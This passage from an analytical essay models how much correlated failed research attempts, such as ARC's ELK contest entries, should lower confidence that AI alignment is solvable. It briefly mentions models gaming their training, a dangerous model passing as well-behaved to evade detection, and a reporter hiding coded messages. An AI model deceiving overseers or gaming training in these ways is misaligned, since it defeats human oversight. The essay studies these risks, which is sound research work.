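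This holds only if the lone proposals were real attempts. A proposal can sit alone because it is too confused to resemble anything else. Such a proposal had almost no chance of success, so its failure means little. An analyst should read the smallest families first, because they take little time and misjudging one of their proposals matters more than misjudging one in a larger family.

Judging panels show another limit of the effective sample size: it measures precision rather than accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But three of the strong models voting alone were correct on 93.3% of the items, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Likewise, recruiting very different but weaker researchers can raise the effective number of attempts without bringing a solution closer.

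An average correlation can also hide a small group of closely linked judges. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges shared a weakness, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. It helps to list the most closely linked pairs alongside the average.

Judges whose errors are correlated don't always share an obvious label, such as model family or company. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs were each made up of judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective size to 1.93. Grouping research proposals by laboratory could similarly miss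 which ones are linked.

### Counting without families

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish three aspects of variety: how many groups there are, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the groups are from one another. The plain count measures only the first. The entropy and inverse-squares counts also reflect evenness, but they are the same whether two groups are closely related or have nothing in common. Counts based on a table of similarities can reflect all three, and they do not require an analyst to draw boundaries between groups.

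The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*) is one such count. The user chooses a similarity measure that gives every item a score of 1 with itself, and applies it to every pair. The resulting table has as many eigenvalues as there are items, and these numbers show how the total variation divides among unrelated directions. For twenty unrelated proposals every eigenvalue is 1, and for twenty identical ones a single eigenvalue is 20 and the rest are 0. In the invented record, with the correlations as similarities, the eigenvalues are about 6.7, 3.3, 2.1, 1.0 and 0.9, followed by fifteen of 0.4.

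Dividing the eigenvalues by 20 makes them add up to 1, like shares, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy. Here it is 10.6, about three times the entropy count of families. The difference comes from the fifteen small eigenvalues, which represent differences between proposals in the same family. If similarity were 1 within families and 0 between them, these eigenvalues would be zero and the score would be 3.6, the same as the entropy count.

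*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other orders in the ecologists' series. Order 2 gives 6.2 for the example and the highest order gives 3.0. Researchers who study judging panels have used the same two formulas under other names. Hossain and colleagues report the order-2 version beside the effective sample size, and Kohli divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue, which gives the highest-order score. Kohli's result was 2.16, close to the 2.18 from the ordinary formula.

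*Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes another similarity-based count, proposed by Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold. It starts from each item's average similarity to the whole collection. For the invented record, it gives 3.8 at order 0, 3.6 at order 1 and 3.4 at order 2, so the order hardly matters there. When all items have equal weight and the similarities are correlations, the order-2 count is the effective sample size. Friedman and Dieng object that this approach misses correlations between the features that make items similar.

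Geneticists have a similar count, the effective number of independent tests. A genetic study may test hundreds of thousands of variants for a link with a disease. Even if each test has only a small chance of a false alarm, that many tests will almost certainly produce some, so researchers demand stronger evidence the more tests they run. But people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many tests partly repeat one another, and a correction that treats every test as independent is too strict. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* counted 262,684 correlated tests as 185,719 independent ones.

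*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) compares four ways to calculate this number from the eigenvalues. All four give 1 when the tests are perfectly correlated, and all but one give the full number of tests when they are unrelated, but they differ in between. For the twenty invented proposals, three of the formulas give 12.0, 14.9 and 17.8. The fourth counts how many eigenvalues, starting with the largest, are needed to exceed a chosen share of the total. That share is usually 99.5%, which gives 20. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* uses a similar rule with a threshold of 90%, which would give 15.

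These numbers are high because two tests with a correlation of 0.6 are still almost as likely to produce at least one false positive as two independent tests. False positives are not the concern when counting failed attempts, so the genetic formulas are a poor fit. The table lists the main counts and the question each is used to answer.

| Count | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 5 | How many families have at least one proposal? |
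| Entropy count | 3.6 | How many equal families would be as hard to guess between? |
| Inverse squares | 2.9 | How many equal families would make a random pair match as often? |
| Effective sample size | 3.4 | How many independent outcomes would give as precise an average? |
| Weighted version | 4.2 | The same, for the best weighted average |
| Vendi score | 10.6 | How many wholly dissimilar proposals would be as varied? |
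| Effective number of tests | 12.0 to 20 | How many independent tests would carry the same risk of a false alarm? |

The effective sample size fits a record of attempts best because it concerns outcomes and allows for attempts that are partly linked. But it measures how precisely an average is known. The right measure of evidence about solvability is the evidence-equivalent number, the number of independent failures that would lower confidence that the problem is solvable as much as the recorded attempts do.

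### Where a correlation can come from

A research proposal fails only once, so applying these formulas to research requires estimating the correlation indirectly. There are three main ways to do this.

The simplest way to estimate how many distinct ideas there are is to ask people who know the field. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to judge how closely two quantities move together. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate and the easiest for people to do. Experience with the subject and training in the method both helped somewhat. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging judgments across several experts or several methods improved accuracy further, with diminishing returns.

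As a check, one can also ask how likely proposal B would have been to work if the problem is solvable and proposal A had worked. If each has a 5% chance on its own, an answer of 24% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, and 62% corresponds to 0.6. Asking about failure is much less informative, because with a correlation of 0.2, learning that A failed raises the chance that B fails only from 95% to 96%.

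Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, which a patient expert could rate. ARC's 197 entries make 19,306, so an analyst would have to rate a random sample. The raters may also share a view of the field, which would make their errors correlated. If five raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, their average is only as informative as 1.9 independent opinions. The experimenters could score people's estimates for accuracy, which nobody can do for proposals that all failed.

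Another approach is to compare the texts by computer, measuring the distance between each pair of embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those behind Kirchner and colleagues' map of the field. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) measures the variety of AI-written research ideas this way, and also reports the Vendi score. It is practical to compute the distances for all 19,306 pairs, but wording affects the results. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from a study of ideas for fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of 0.37. Two products from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Deng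 and colleagues sorted the ideas into categories by meaning instead.

A computer comparing ideas from the ELK contest would probably make errors in both directions. Most entrants borrowed ARC's words, such as "reporter" and "predictor", so unrelated proposals would look alike. A reporter that hides a code in its wording and one that hides it in facts about the moon would look less alike than they are.

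A similarity score also has no natural conversion into a correlation. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* gives a common formula for turning a distance D into a similarity, e^(−uD), where the user chooses the scaling factor u. A distance of 0.29 becomes a similarity of 0.75 if u is 1 and 0.23 if u is 5. Su and colleagues found that the choice of summary measure matters as well. They tested 21 embedding-based measures of variety on collections in which only the number of groups, their evenness or the difference between them changed. The most commonly used measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Differences between groups, which matter most for counting distinct ideas, were the hardest to detect.

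The remaining approach compares proposals by the objections that defeated them. The overlap between two proposals is the number of objections that apply to both, divided by the number that apply to either. Across the three recurring objections in the earlier table, the average overlap between pairs of the nine main ELK strategies is 0.31. If we treat overlap as correlation, the nine strategies are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

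But separately counting the computation and information forms of the objection about simulating a person lowers the average overlap to 0.21 and raises the result to 3.3. Both figures are rough because they depend on how that table sorts the strategies. They also count strategies rather than entries. Most prizewinners used the same strategy, so a count that weighted every entry equally would probably be lower.

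Overlap in objections comes closest to what the formulas require, because a shared objection is a reason for two attempts to fail together. But an incomplete list of objections makes proposals look more independent than they are, and an objection vague enough to apply to everything makes them look more alike. Two proposals can also face the same objection when only one of them can be repaired.

I would start with overlap, ask experts to rate a sample of pairs, and use text similarity only to find pairs the sorters might have missed. If a pair's ratings differ greatly from its overlap, the sorters should reread both proposals.

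### How far the answer moves

The table gives the effective sample size of the twenty invented proposals for different correlations.

| Within families | Between families: 0 | Between families: 0.1 | Between families: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The correlation between families has more influence than the correlation within them, because 132 of the 190 pairs consist of proposals from different families. It is also harder to judge, because sorters know why they put two proposals together but rarely ask how unrelated proposals in different families are. An assumption the whole field takes for granted would show up only in the between-family correlation.

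Redrawing the families changes the answer too. Here ρ is again 0.6 within families and 0.1 between them.

| Grouping | Plain count | Entropy count | Inverse squares | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Split the ten into two fives | 6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Merge the ten and the five | 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Merge the two lone proposals | 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

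Merging the two largest families and merging the two lone proposals each lower the plain count by one, but merging the lone proposals barely changes the effective sample size. So disagreements about the largest families are the ones worth settling.

An analyst should report a range that covers every reasonable grouping and correlation. Across the first three groupings and all the correlations above, the effective sample size runs from 1.8 to 8.6. A useful report would give that range, with 3.4 as the central estimate. It would also explain that the low end requires the two largest families to be one idea and the high end requires the largest to be two, so that a reader who doubts the estimate knows which fifteen proposals to reread. The range is wide, but even 8.6 is less than half of the twenty proposals.

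## How far correlated failure should lower confidence

To calculate how much a record of failed attempts should lower confidence that a solution exists, Bayes' rule requires the probability that every attempt would have failed if the problem were solvable. For n independent attempts, each with probability p of success if the problem is solvable, this is (1 − p)^n. For correlated attempts it is larger, by an amount that depends on why they fail together. An effective sample size of 3.4 or 8.6 is therefore not enough to determine how far confidence should fall.

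Two models cover the main cases. The family model suits records that an analyst can sort into families, and the beta-binomial model suits the rest. For illustration, the calculations assume a starting confidence of 0.50 and a 5% chance that each attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable.

### Families that can work or cannot

Suppose the problem is solvable. Each family is viable with probability v, meaning that its shared assumption is true and some attempt within it could succeed. An attempt succeeds with probability r in a viable family and always fails in a family that isn't viable. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.25, each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

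A family of m attempts can fail completely in two ways. Its shared assumption may be false, which has probability 1 − v, or the assumption may be true and all m attempts may miss anyway. Adding the two gives:

chance that the whole family fails = 1 − v + v(1 − r)^m

This is 0.95 for one attempt, 0.85 for five and 0.805 for thirteen. It never falls below 0.8, because no amount of work helps if the assumption is false. If each family's viability is independent of the others', the chance that every attempt in the record fails is the product of the families' individual chances of failure. For k families that researchers have tried thoroughly, this product approaches (1 − v)^k.

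The 197 proposals in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) fall into sixteen families if each strategy ARC described counts as one, nine if only the main strategies count, and three if proposals are grouped by recurring objection. They form a single family if everything depends on ARC's premise that simulating a person is simpler than translating honestly. The table shows the confidence that remains after 197 failures spread evenly over the families, assuming each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

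| Chance that a family is viable (v) | Chance of success in a viable family (r) | 16 families | 9 families | 3 families | 1 family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

If all 197 attempts were independent, confidence would fall to 0.00004. In the row with v at 0.2, even the most generous sorting leaves confidence hundreds of times higher.

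The choice of v matters about as much as the number of families. With sixteen families, raising v from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the resulting confidence from 0.31 to 0.03, even though the chance of success per attempt stays the same. When v is high, a typical family had a decent chance of containing a solution, so exhausting one should lower confidence much more than when most families were unlikely to contain one. Old mathematics problems that were eventually solved are one source of evidence about v, because their solutions show which lines of attack could have worked.

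Assuming that the proposals were spread evenly across families also overstates how much their failure should lower confidence. Most of the prizewinning ELK entries followed one strategy. If 137 of the proposals belonged to one family and the other fifteen families had four each, confidence would be 0.08 instead of 0.03, because four attempts are too few to exhaust a family when r is 0.25.

### The first attempt and the thirteenth

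Twelve failures in one family lower the chance that it is viable from 20% to 0.8%, since a viable family would produce twelve misses in a row only about 3% of the time. A thirteenth attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success, and its failure multiplies the odds of solvability by 0.998. A failed first attempt in a new family multiplies them by 0.95. Measured by the logarithms of these factors, which add where the factors multiply, the first failure in the new family is about 26 times as much evidence as the thirteenth in the old one.

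Ten failures in one family leave confidence at 0.45, while ten failures in ten families leave it at 0.37.

However, first attempts are often clumsy, and later ones benefit from earlier mistakes. Even if a first attempt in a viable family has only a 5% chance of success instead of 25%, it still provides about five times as much evidence as the thirteenth attempt in the old family. This comparison is not advice about where to work, because a family with a partial success should have a higher v than a new one.

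### What a shared failure counts against

When attempts that rest on the same assumption all fail, the failures are mostly evidence against that assumption. If the problem is solvable, thirteen failures in one family lower the chance that the family's assumption is true from 20% to 0.6%. The same failures lower confidence that the problem is solvable only from 50% to 45%.

Whole families of approaches can also fail together. For example, every ELK strategy that ARC sorted would fail if nobody could make a reporter honest. Suppose a field-wide premise like this has a 0.5 probability of being true. If it is true, each of the sixteen families is viable with probability 0.4, and if it is false, none is, so v still averages 0.2. If researchers try all sixteen thoroughly and fail, the probability that the premise is true falls from 0.5 to 0.0003. Confidence that the problem is solvable falls to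 0.33, whereas sixteen unlinked families would have lowered it to 0.03.

Someone who believes in a solution can blame a group of failures on whatever the attempts had in common, but this isn't just an excuse to carry on believing, because they must still lower their confidence. Before the failures, half of that confidence rested on solutions that used the shared premise, and that half is gone. The rest depends on solutions that do without the premise, and the believer ought to be able to say something about what those might look like.

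Whether to blame the premise or the problem also depends on how general the premise is. Plenty of strategies remain if researchers drop the idea that a reporter should read only a few activations, but very few would remain if they dropped the idea that a model's knowledge has any stable form that people could read.

### When nobody can sort the record

Outsiders cannot sort most of the ELK entries that won nothing into groups. They can still apply the beta-binomial model to such a record, because it needs only the number of attempts, the average chance of success and the correlation between attempts.

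The model assumes that all attempts on a solvable problem have the same unknown chance of success, q. Beliefs about q follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two attempts is 1/(a + b + 1). An average of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2 require a = 0.2 and b = 3.8.

These values describe someone who thinks attempts are probably almost hopeless but might be quite promising. This person sees about a 55% chance that q is below 1% and about an 8% chance that it is above 20%. Much of the 5% average comes from the possibility that q is above 20%.

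The beta distribution makes updating easy, because each failure simply adds 1 to b. After n failures the chance that the next attempt also fails is (3.8 + n)/(4 + n). The chance that a whole record fails is the product of these fractions:

chance that n attempts all fail = (3.8/4) × (4.8/5) × (5.8/6) × … × ((2.8 + n)/(3 + n))

| Failures | Chance that all fail if the problem is solvable | Confidence afterwards | Chance that the next attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable |
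|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| 197 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.02% |

The early failures lower confidence the most, because they make high values of q much less likely. After 197 failures, if the problem is solvable, attempts of this kind must almost never succeed, so another failure is expected.

The model treats every pair of attempts alike, so it cannot distinguish a proposal that starts a new family from a thirteenth variation on an old one. It is best used as a check on the family model, or when the record contains little more than a total.

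### The evidence-equivalent number

Confidence after a record of failures depends on the prior as well as the attempts. The evidence-equivalent number describes the attempts alone, by converting them into independent failures with the same 5% chance of success each. Write F for the chance that the whole record fails if the problem is solvable. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to F and solving for N gives:

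evidence-equivalent number = ln F / ln(1 − p)

For 197 failures in the beta-binomial model, F is 0.443. Dividing its logarithm, −0.815, by ln 0.95, which is −0.0513, gives about 16, so the 197 failures are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. Twenty failures in the same model are equivalent to 7.5 independent ones.

| How the 197 attempts are linked | F | Confidence afterwards | Evidence-equivalent number |
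|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 197 |
| 16 families | 0.03 | 0.03 | about 70 |
| 9 families | 0.13 | 0.12 | 39 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 16 |
| 3 families | 0.51 | 0.34 | 13 |
| 1 family | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4.4 |

The rows for families use v = 0.2 and r = 0.25 and assume that researchers have tried each family thoroughly. One exhausted family then counts as 4.4 independent failures.

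Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent attempts understates how far confidence should fall. With a correlation of 0.2, the 197 entries have an effective sample size of 4.9, and 0.95^4.9 gives a confidence of 0.44. The beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives 0.31.

The shortcut fails because the effective sample size describes an average, while solvability depends on whether at least one attempt would have succeeded. If the problem is solvable, 4.9 independent attempts have a 22% chance of at least one success, while the 197 correlated attempts have a 56% chance. The evidence-equivalent number in the beta-binomial model also keeps growing by about 2.7 each time the record doubles, while the effective sample size levels off at 5.

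The correlation between attempts is not enough to determine how far failures should lower confidence. Two attempts in the same family have a correlation of r(1 − v)/(1 − vr), which is 0.21 for the values above and almost the same as the 0.2 in the beta-binomial model. Yet 197 failures in one family leave confidence at 0.44, whereas 197 failures in the beta-binomial model leave it at 0.31. In the family model, an attempt built on a false assumption has no chance of success, so further failures in that family soon stop lowering confidence. In the beta-binomial model, every attempt has some chance of success, however small, so a long enough run of failures still lowers confidence.

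Someone who estimates a correlation therefore also has to decide which kind it is. The family model fits better if the attempts share a premise that is either true or false, and the beta-binomial model fits better if they are linked because the problem might be harder than people think.

### Does varied evidence count for more?

Philosophers have debated a more general form of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Most scientists take the thesis for granted. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which it sometimes fails, and *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) examines why.

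In the model, two reports support a hypothesis, and each comes from a source that may be unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a favourable report with some fixed probability, whatever the truth is. The reports may come from two sources whose reliability is unrelated, or from one source used twice.

Suppose that a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.50, a source has a probability w = 0.2 of being reliable, and an unreliable source reports favourably with probability u = 0.2. Two favourable reports from separate sources raise the hypothesis to 0.84, while two from the same source raise it to 0.88. The same source raises it more because an unreliable source would probably have contradicted itself or reported against the hypothesis, so two favourable reports suggest that the source is reliable. Two favourable reports from the same source give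 more support than two from separate sources whenever (1 − u)(1 − w) is above 0.5.

Claveau objected that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like a coin toss. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the official explanation was a defect in the equipment. Running the same apparatus again would have reproduced the error. Another group, ICARUS, measured the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam.

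When Claveau changed the model so that an unreliable source always errs in the same direction, a second report from the same source added nothing. In the example, confidence stays at 0.69, the same as after a single report, while reports from separate sources still raise it to 0.84. The thesis holds without exception in this version of the model.

This scheme fits failed attempts well if the hypothesis is that the problem is unsolvable and each failure is a report in its favour. A reliable attempt is one that would have succeeded on a solvable problem. An unreliable attempt would have failed anyway, so u is 1 and the condition for an exception can never hold. Two failures then multiply the odds of solvability by (1 − w)² if they come from separate sources, and by (1 − w) if they come from the same source. The family model gives the same factors for two exhausted families and for one, with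 v in place of w.

The exception could return under a lenient standard of success. Some methods appear to work because they pass whatever test people set, and for those u is below 1. If a flawed method would usually have produced a false success, its repeated failure suggests that the test is sound, and trying the same method twice becomes informative. This is unlikely for ELK, because ARC's breaker is there to prevent false successes, but it is easier to imagine for methods that developers judge by a model's good behaviour.

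Claveau then allowed intermediate degrees of independence and found that the thesis can fail here too, but only when a source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In one kind of exception, reliable sources are very rare and unreliable ones almost always report favourably, which is uncomfortably close to a field where most attempts are hopeless. The exception disappears if hopeless attempts never look successful. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether Claveau's exceptions come from the way he measured independence, and some have found other exceptions.

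In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson treats two pieces of evidence as independent, roughly, if learning one does not change how strongly the other supports the hypothesis. By this test, the thirteenth failure in a family is not independent of the other twelve, because after them it carries only a small fraction of the weight it would have carried alone. The test also explains why independence matters only if the problem is solvable, because attempts on an unsolvable problem are all certain to fail, so learning of one failure cannot make another more likely.

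*Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* starts from the philosopher Paul Horwich's idea that varied evidence is stronger because it rules out more rival hypotheses. The rivals to "this problem is unsolvable" are claims such as "a reporter trained to be useful to another AI would solve it" and "a compressed state would solve it". Ten failed attempts weaken ten rivals if each tried a different idea, but only one if they all tried the same idea. The paper finds that Horwich's approach justifies preferring varied evidence only in a fairly narrow range of cases, and looks for ways to extend it. A list of families of attempts, each with its own way of succeeding, seems close to the kind of case where the approach works.

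### No solution, or only a hard problem

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines whether a theory that nobody can yet test, such as string theory, is more likely to be right if scientists have looked hard for another theory that meets the same requirements and have not found one.

Dawid and colleagues proved that a failed search for alternatives to a theory raises the probability that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The proof rests on five assumptions. For example, it assumes that a failed search is more likely if few alternatives exist, and that the fewer alternatives exist, the more likely it is that scientists have already found the right theory. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

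The same argument applies to solutions, with "few alternatives" replaced by "no solutions". But Dawid and colleagues also point out a weakness that applies here too. Whether scientists find an alternative depends on how many there are, how difficult the search is, how clever the searchers are and what tools they have. A failed search therefore also supports the idea that the problem is too hard for current science, perhaps more strongly than it supports the theory.

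Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem is unsolvable, a 25% chance that it is solvable and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a 25% chance that it is solvable but beyond the people who have tried so far. The average chance of success per attempt on a solvable problem is still 5%. Twenty independent failures raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable from 50% to 64%, and the probability that it is solvable but too hard for these people from 25% to 32%. Both rise by the same factor, so no number of further failures by similar people could lower confidence in solvability below a third.

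Other evidence is needed to tell whether the attempts failed because of the problem or because of the searchers. A proof that some class of solutions cannot exist counts against solvability in a way that another failed attempt does not. Attempts with new tools or by a different kind of researcher would test whether the searchers were the cause.

How much the argument supports a theory depends on the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only with implausibly tuned priors. Dawid's reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, argues that a successful research field can plausibly supply the necessary priors. In their original paper, Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on similar theories in the same research programme whose predictions have come true, since repeated success suggests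 that there were few alternatives. This helps string theory, which belongs to a branch of physics with a good record. The equivalent for alignment would be a set of comparable problems that researchers have since solved or proved unsolvable, but it is not obvious which problems are comparable.

Dawid and colleagues count two theories as different only if they make different predictions and solve the scientific problem differently, so changing the value of a parameter does not make a new theory. For example, physicists in the 1980s thought that only the Higgs mechanism could account for the data. They were confident in the general principle, although they knew it could take many specific forms and had no great trust in any one of them. An analyst who treats a family of attempts as one idea with many versions is following the same rule.

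### Ideas that nobody has had

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford drew a less encouraging lesson from the history of failed searches. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence as well and that later scientists adopted. The physicists who accepted Newton's theory of gravity, for example, had never conceived of Einstein's. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) defends this problem of unconceived alternatives as deeper than the familiar argument that today's theories will probably turn out false because most past ones did.

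If Stanford is right, the fact that no one has thought of a solution is weak evidence that none exists. But with sixteen families and v at 0.2, the family model gives a 97% chance that at least one family is viable if the problem is solvable. This amounts to assuming that, if a solution exists, the contest's entrants had almost certainly found the right general idea already. Someone who doubts this should use a lower v.

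In fact the details of v and the number of families matter only through this one figure. Write c for the chance that, if the problem is solvable, the families people have tried include a viable one. If they have tried them thoroughly and failed, and the initial confidence was 0.50, what remains is:

confidence = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

With c at 0.97 this is 0.03, with c at 0.8 it is 0.17, and with c at 0.5 it is 0.33. I find the most useful question to ask anyone who draws a strong conclusion from a long record is how likely it was that the solution, if it exists, was among the kinds of approach people tried.

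In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén replied to Stanford that how likely such unconceived rivals are depends on social and historical facts, including how scientific communities are organised. If so, c should differ between fields. A large field whose members compete to overturn one another's ideas has probably considered more possibilities than a small one whose members read the same report before they start. The ELK entrants were more like the small field, and ARC's surprise at how much their proposals converged is a reason to keep c well below 0.97.

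This gives limited comfort, because setting c close to 0 makes any record of failure irrelevant, even the record for perpetual motion machines. A low c therefore needs a reason, such as a young field or known approaches that nobody has tried yet.

### Starting from how hard the problem might be

The models so far are based on how likely each attempt was to succeed. Another approach is to model how much work the problem needs. Cotton-Barratt contrasted giving a laptop to every child, where we could estimate the cost fairly well, with research problems that might take anything from a modest effort to an enormous one. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that people solve each problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, on it.

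When we have almost no idea how difficult a problem is, a reasonable starting point is to spread the probability for D evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 person-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. Each doubling of total effort then has the same chance of reaching D, and the expected benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. *Areas of endeavour* extends this analysis from single problems to whole fields.

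Suppose a solvable problem takes between one person-year and a million to solve, a range of about 20 doublings, each with a 5% chance of containing the threshold. At 10,000 person-years, roughly the middle of the earlier estimates for AI safety and alignment, the field has gone through two thirds of those doublings without success, and confidence that the problem is solvable falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If it is solvable, the next doubling has a 15% chance of solving it.

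The answer depends on the upper limit of the range. Confidence would be 0.17 with a limit of 100,000 person-years and 0.33 with a limit of 100 million. If part of the work is slow and predictable, the range should start above one person-year. For a problem that needs at least 1,000 person-years of routine work, it should start at 1,000.

The record of work on worst-case ELK looks short. Using the earlier illustrative figures, the contest and ARC's own first nine months came to about four person-years. That is a tenth of the way along a logarithmic scale from one to a million, so confidence falls only to 0.47.

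*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* helps bound these guesses. It takes a 10% chance of a solution per doubling of resources as its baseline and argues that most problems solvable in theory are at most ten times harder to make progress on, which would mean a 1% chance per doubling for the hardest of them. For a problem that hard, the roughly thirteen doublings from one person-year to 10,000 without a solution would leave confidence at 0.46. At the baseline rate, the chance of a solution would reach 100% after ten doublings, so a problem still open after thirteen must be harder than the baseline or unsolvable.

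People may disagree about alignment because they hold different distributions for D. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025) illustrates this with Chris Olah's graph of three distributions over how hard AI safety might be. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. On that view, success so far covers the easy part of the scale and is not much evidence about the rest.

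### What ARC thought, and thinks now

In a 2022 comment on ARC's contest results, Mark Xu put the chance of a solution to the whole problem, in the worst case, at "maybe 1/3rd". He did not say whether this was the chance that a solution exists or that ARC would find one, and he gave no starting figure. Still, a third is about what the family model gives for three exhausted families, and far above the 0.00004 that 197 independent failures would imply.

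Xu's reasons also fit the idea that when attempts fail together, the failures should first lower confidence in the assumptions those attempts share. He wrote that ARC still had several open lines of work and was relying on a set of intuitions about why ELK ought to be possible. It would probably continue until something showed that those intuitions were wrong or a long time had passed without tangible progress.

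ARC has since dropped most of the approaches in its ELK report. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC now plans to watch a model during training and record the structure it acquires. ARC would use that record to build an estimator that predicts the model's behaviour from its internal workings. The estimator should be able to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never appeared in testing, and developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

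Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives ARC's plan roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make ARC's work obsolete. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them. In a comment under the post, he says that ARC cannot yet do this "even for the simplest networks".

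The 10% has a different target from Xu's one in three, so it is not a revision of that figure. It also has a deadline, and a problem can be solvable without anybody solving it in time.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is more pessimistic. One of his objections was that some facts about a model have no explanation beyond the data, such as its tendency to follow "Barack" with "Obama". If ARC allows such facts, "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" might be accepted as one, and a dangerous model could go undetected. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now tries to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained facts only about the data a model encounters. He called the new position bolder and easier to falsify, and considered this good news whether it leads ARC to succeed or to fail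 faster.

Christiano also thinks most other alignment work would fail together. He sorts it into research on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, on preventing harmful behaviour, and on detecting misalignment. He calls the approaches to shaping behaviour "very correlated with one another", because capable models might learn to game their training however developers adjust it. He expects methods for preventing harm to break down at a similar point, once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

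According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The two statements concern somewhat different levels of AI, but together they give a rough idea of the correlation he has in mind. If every approach had even odds and all were independent, two approaches would both fail 25% of the time, and five would all fail only 3% of the time. His 20–30% for the whole field matches the failure rate of about two such approaches, or about four if each had a 30% chance of success.

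A commenter disputed the sorting, arguing that most of what developers call alignment is reinforcement learning with environments chosen to reward good behaviour, and that this falls into none of the three categories. Christiano answered that he counts such work as an existing technique, though he was more hopeful than the commenter that refining it would help. If the commenter is right, the field's deployed methods are close to a single family.

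Christiano names one exception, ambitious interpretability, which tries to explain a model's workings fully enough to train against the explanation. He considers it similar to ARC's agenda and thinks people should analyse them the same way. The two approaches may therefore belong to one family, in which case the failure of ARC's second bet would count against both.

He expects that, if ARC's plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. A clear failure would be unusually informative. Suppose someone gives even odds that ARC's ambitious goals are achievable. A 10% overall chance of success then implies a 20% chance if the goals are achievable. A clear failure would lower that person's confidence that they are achievable from 0.50 to 0.44, the same drop as exhausting one family produced above. If ARC instead ran out of time with only a quarter of the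 plan tested, confidence would fall to 0.49.

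## Counting attempts made by AI systems

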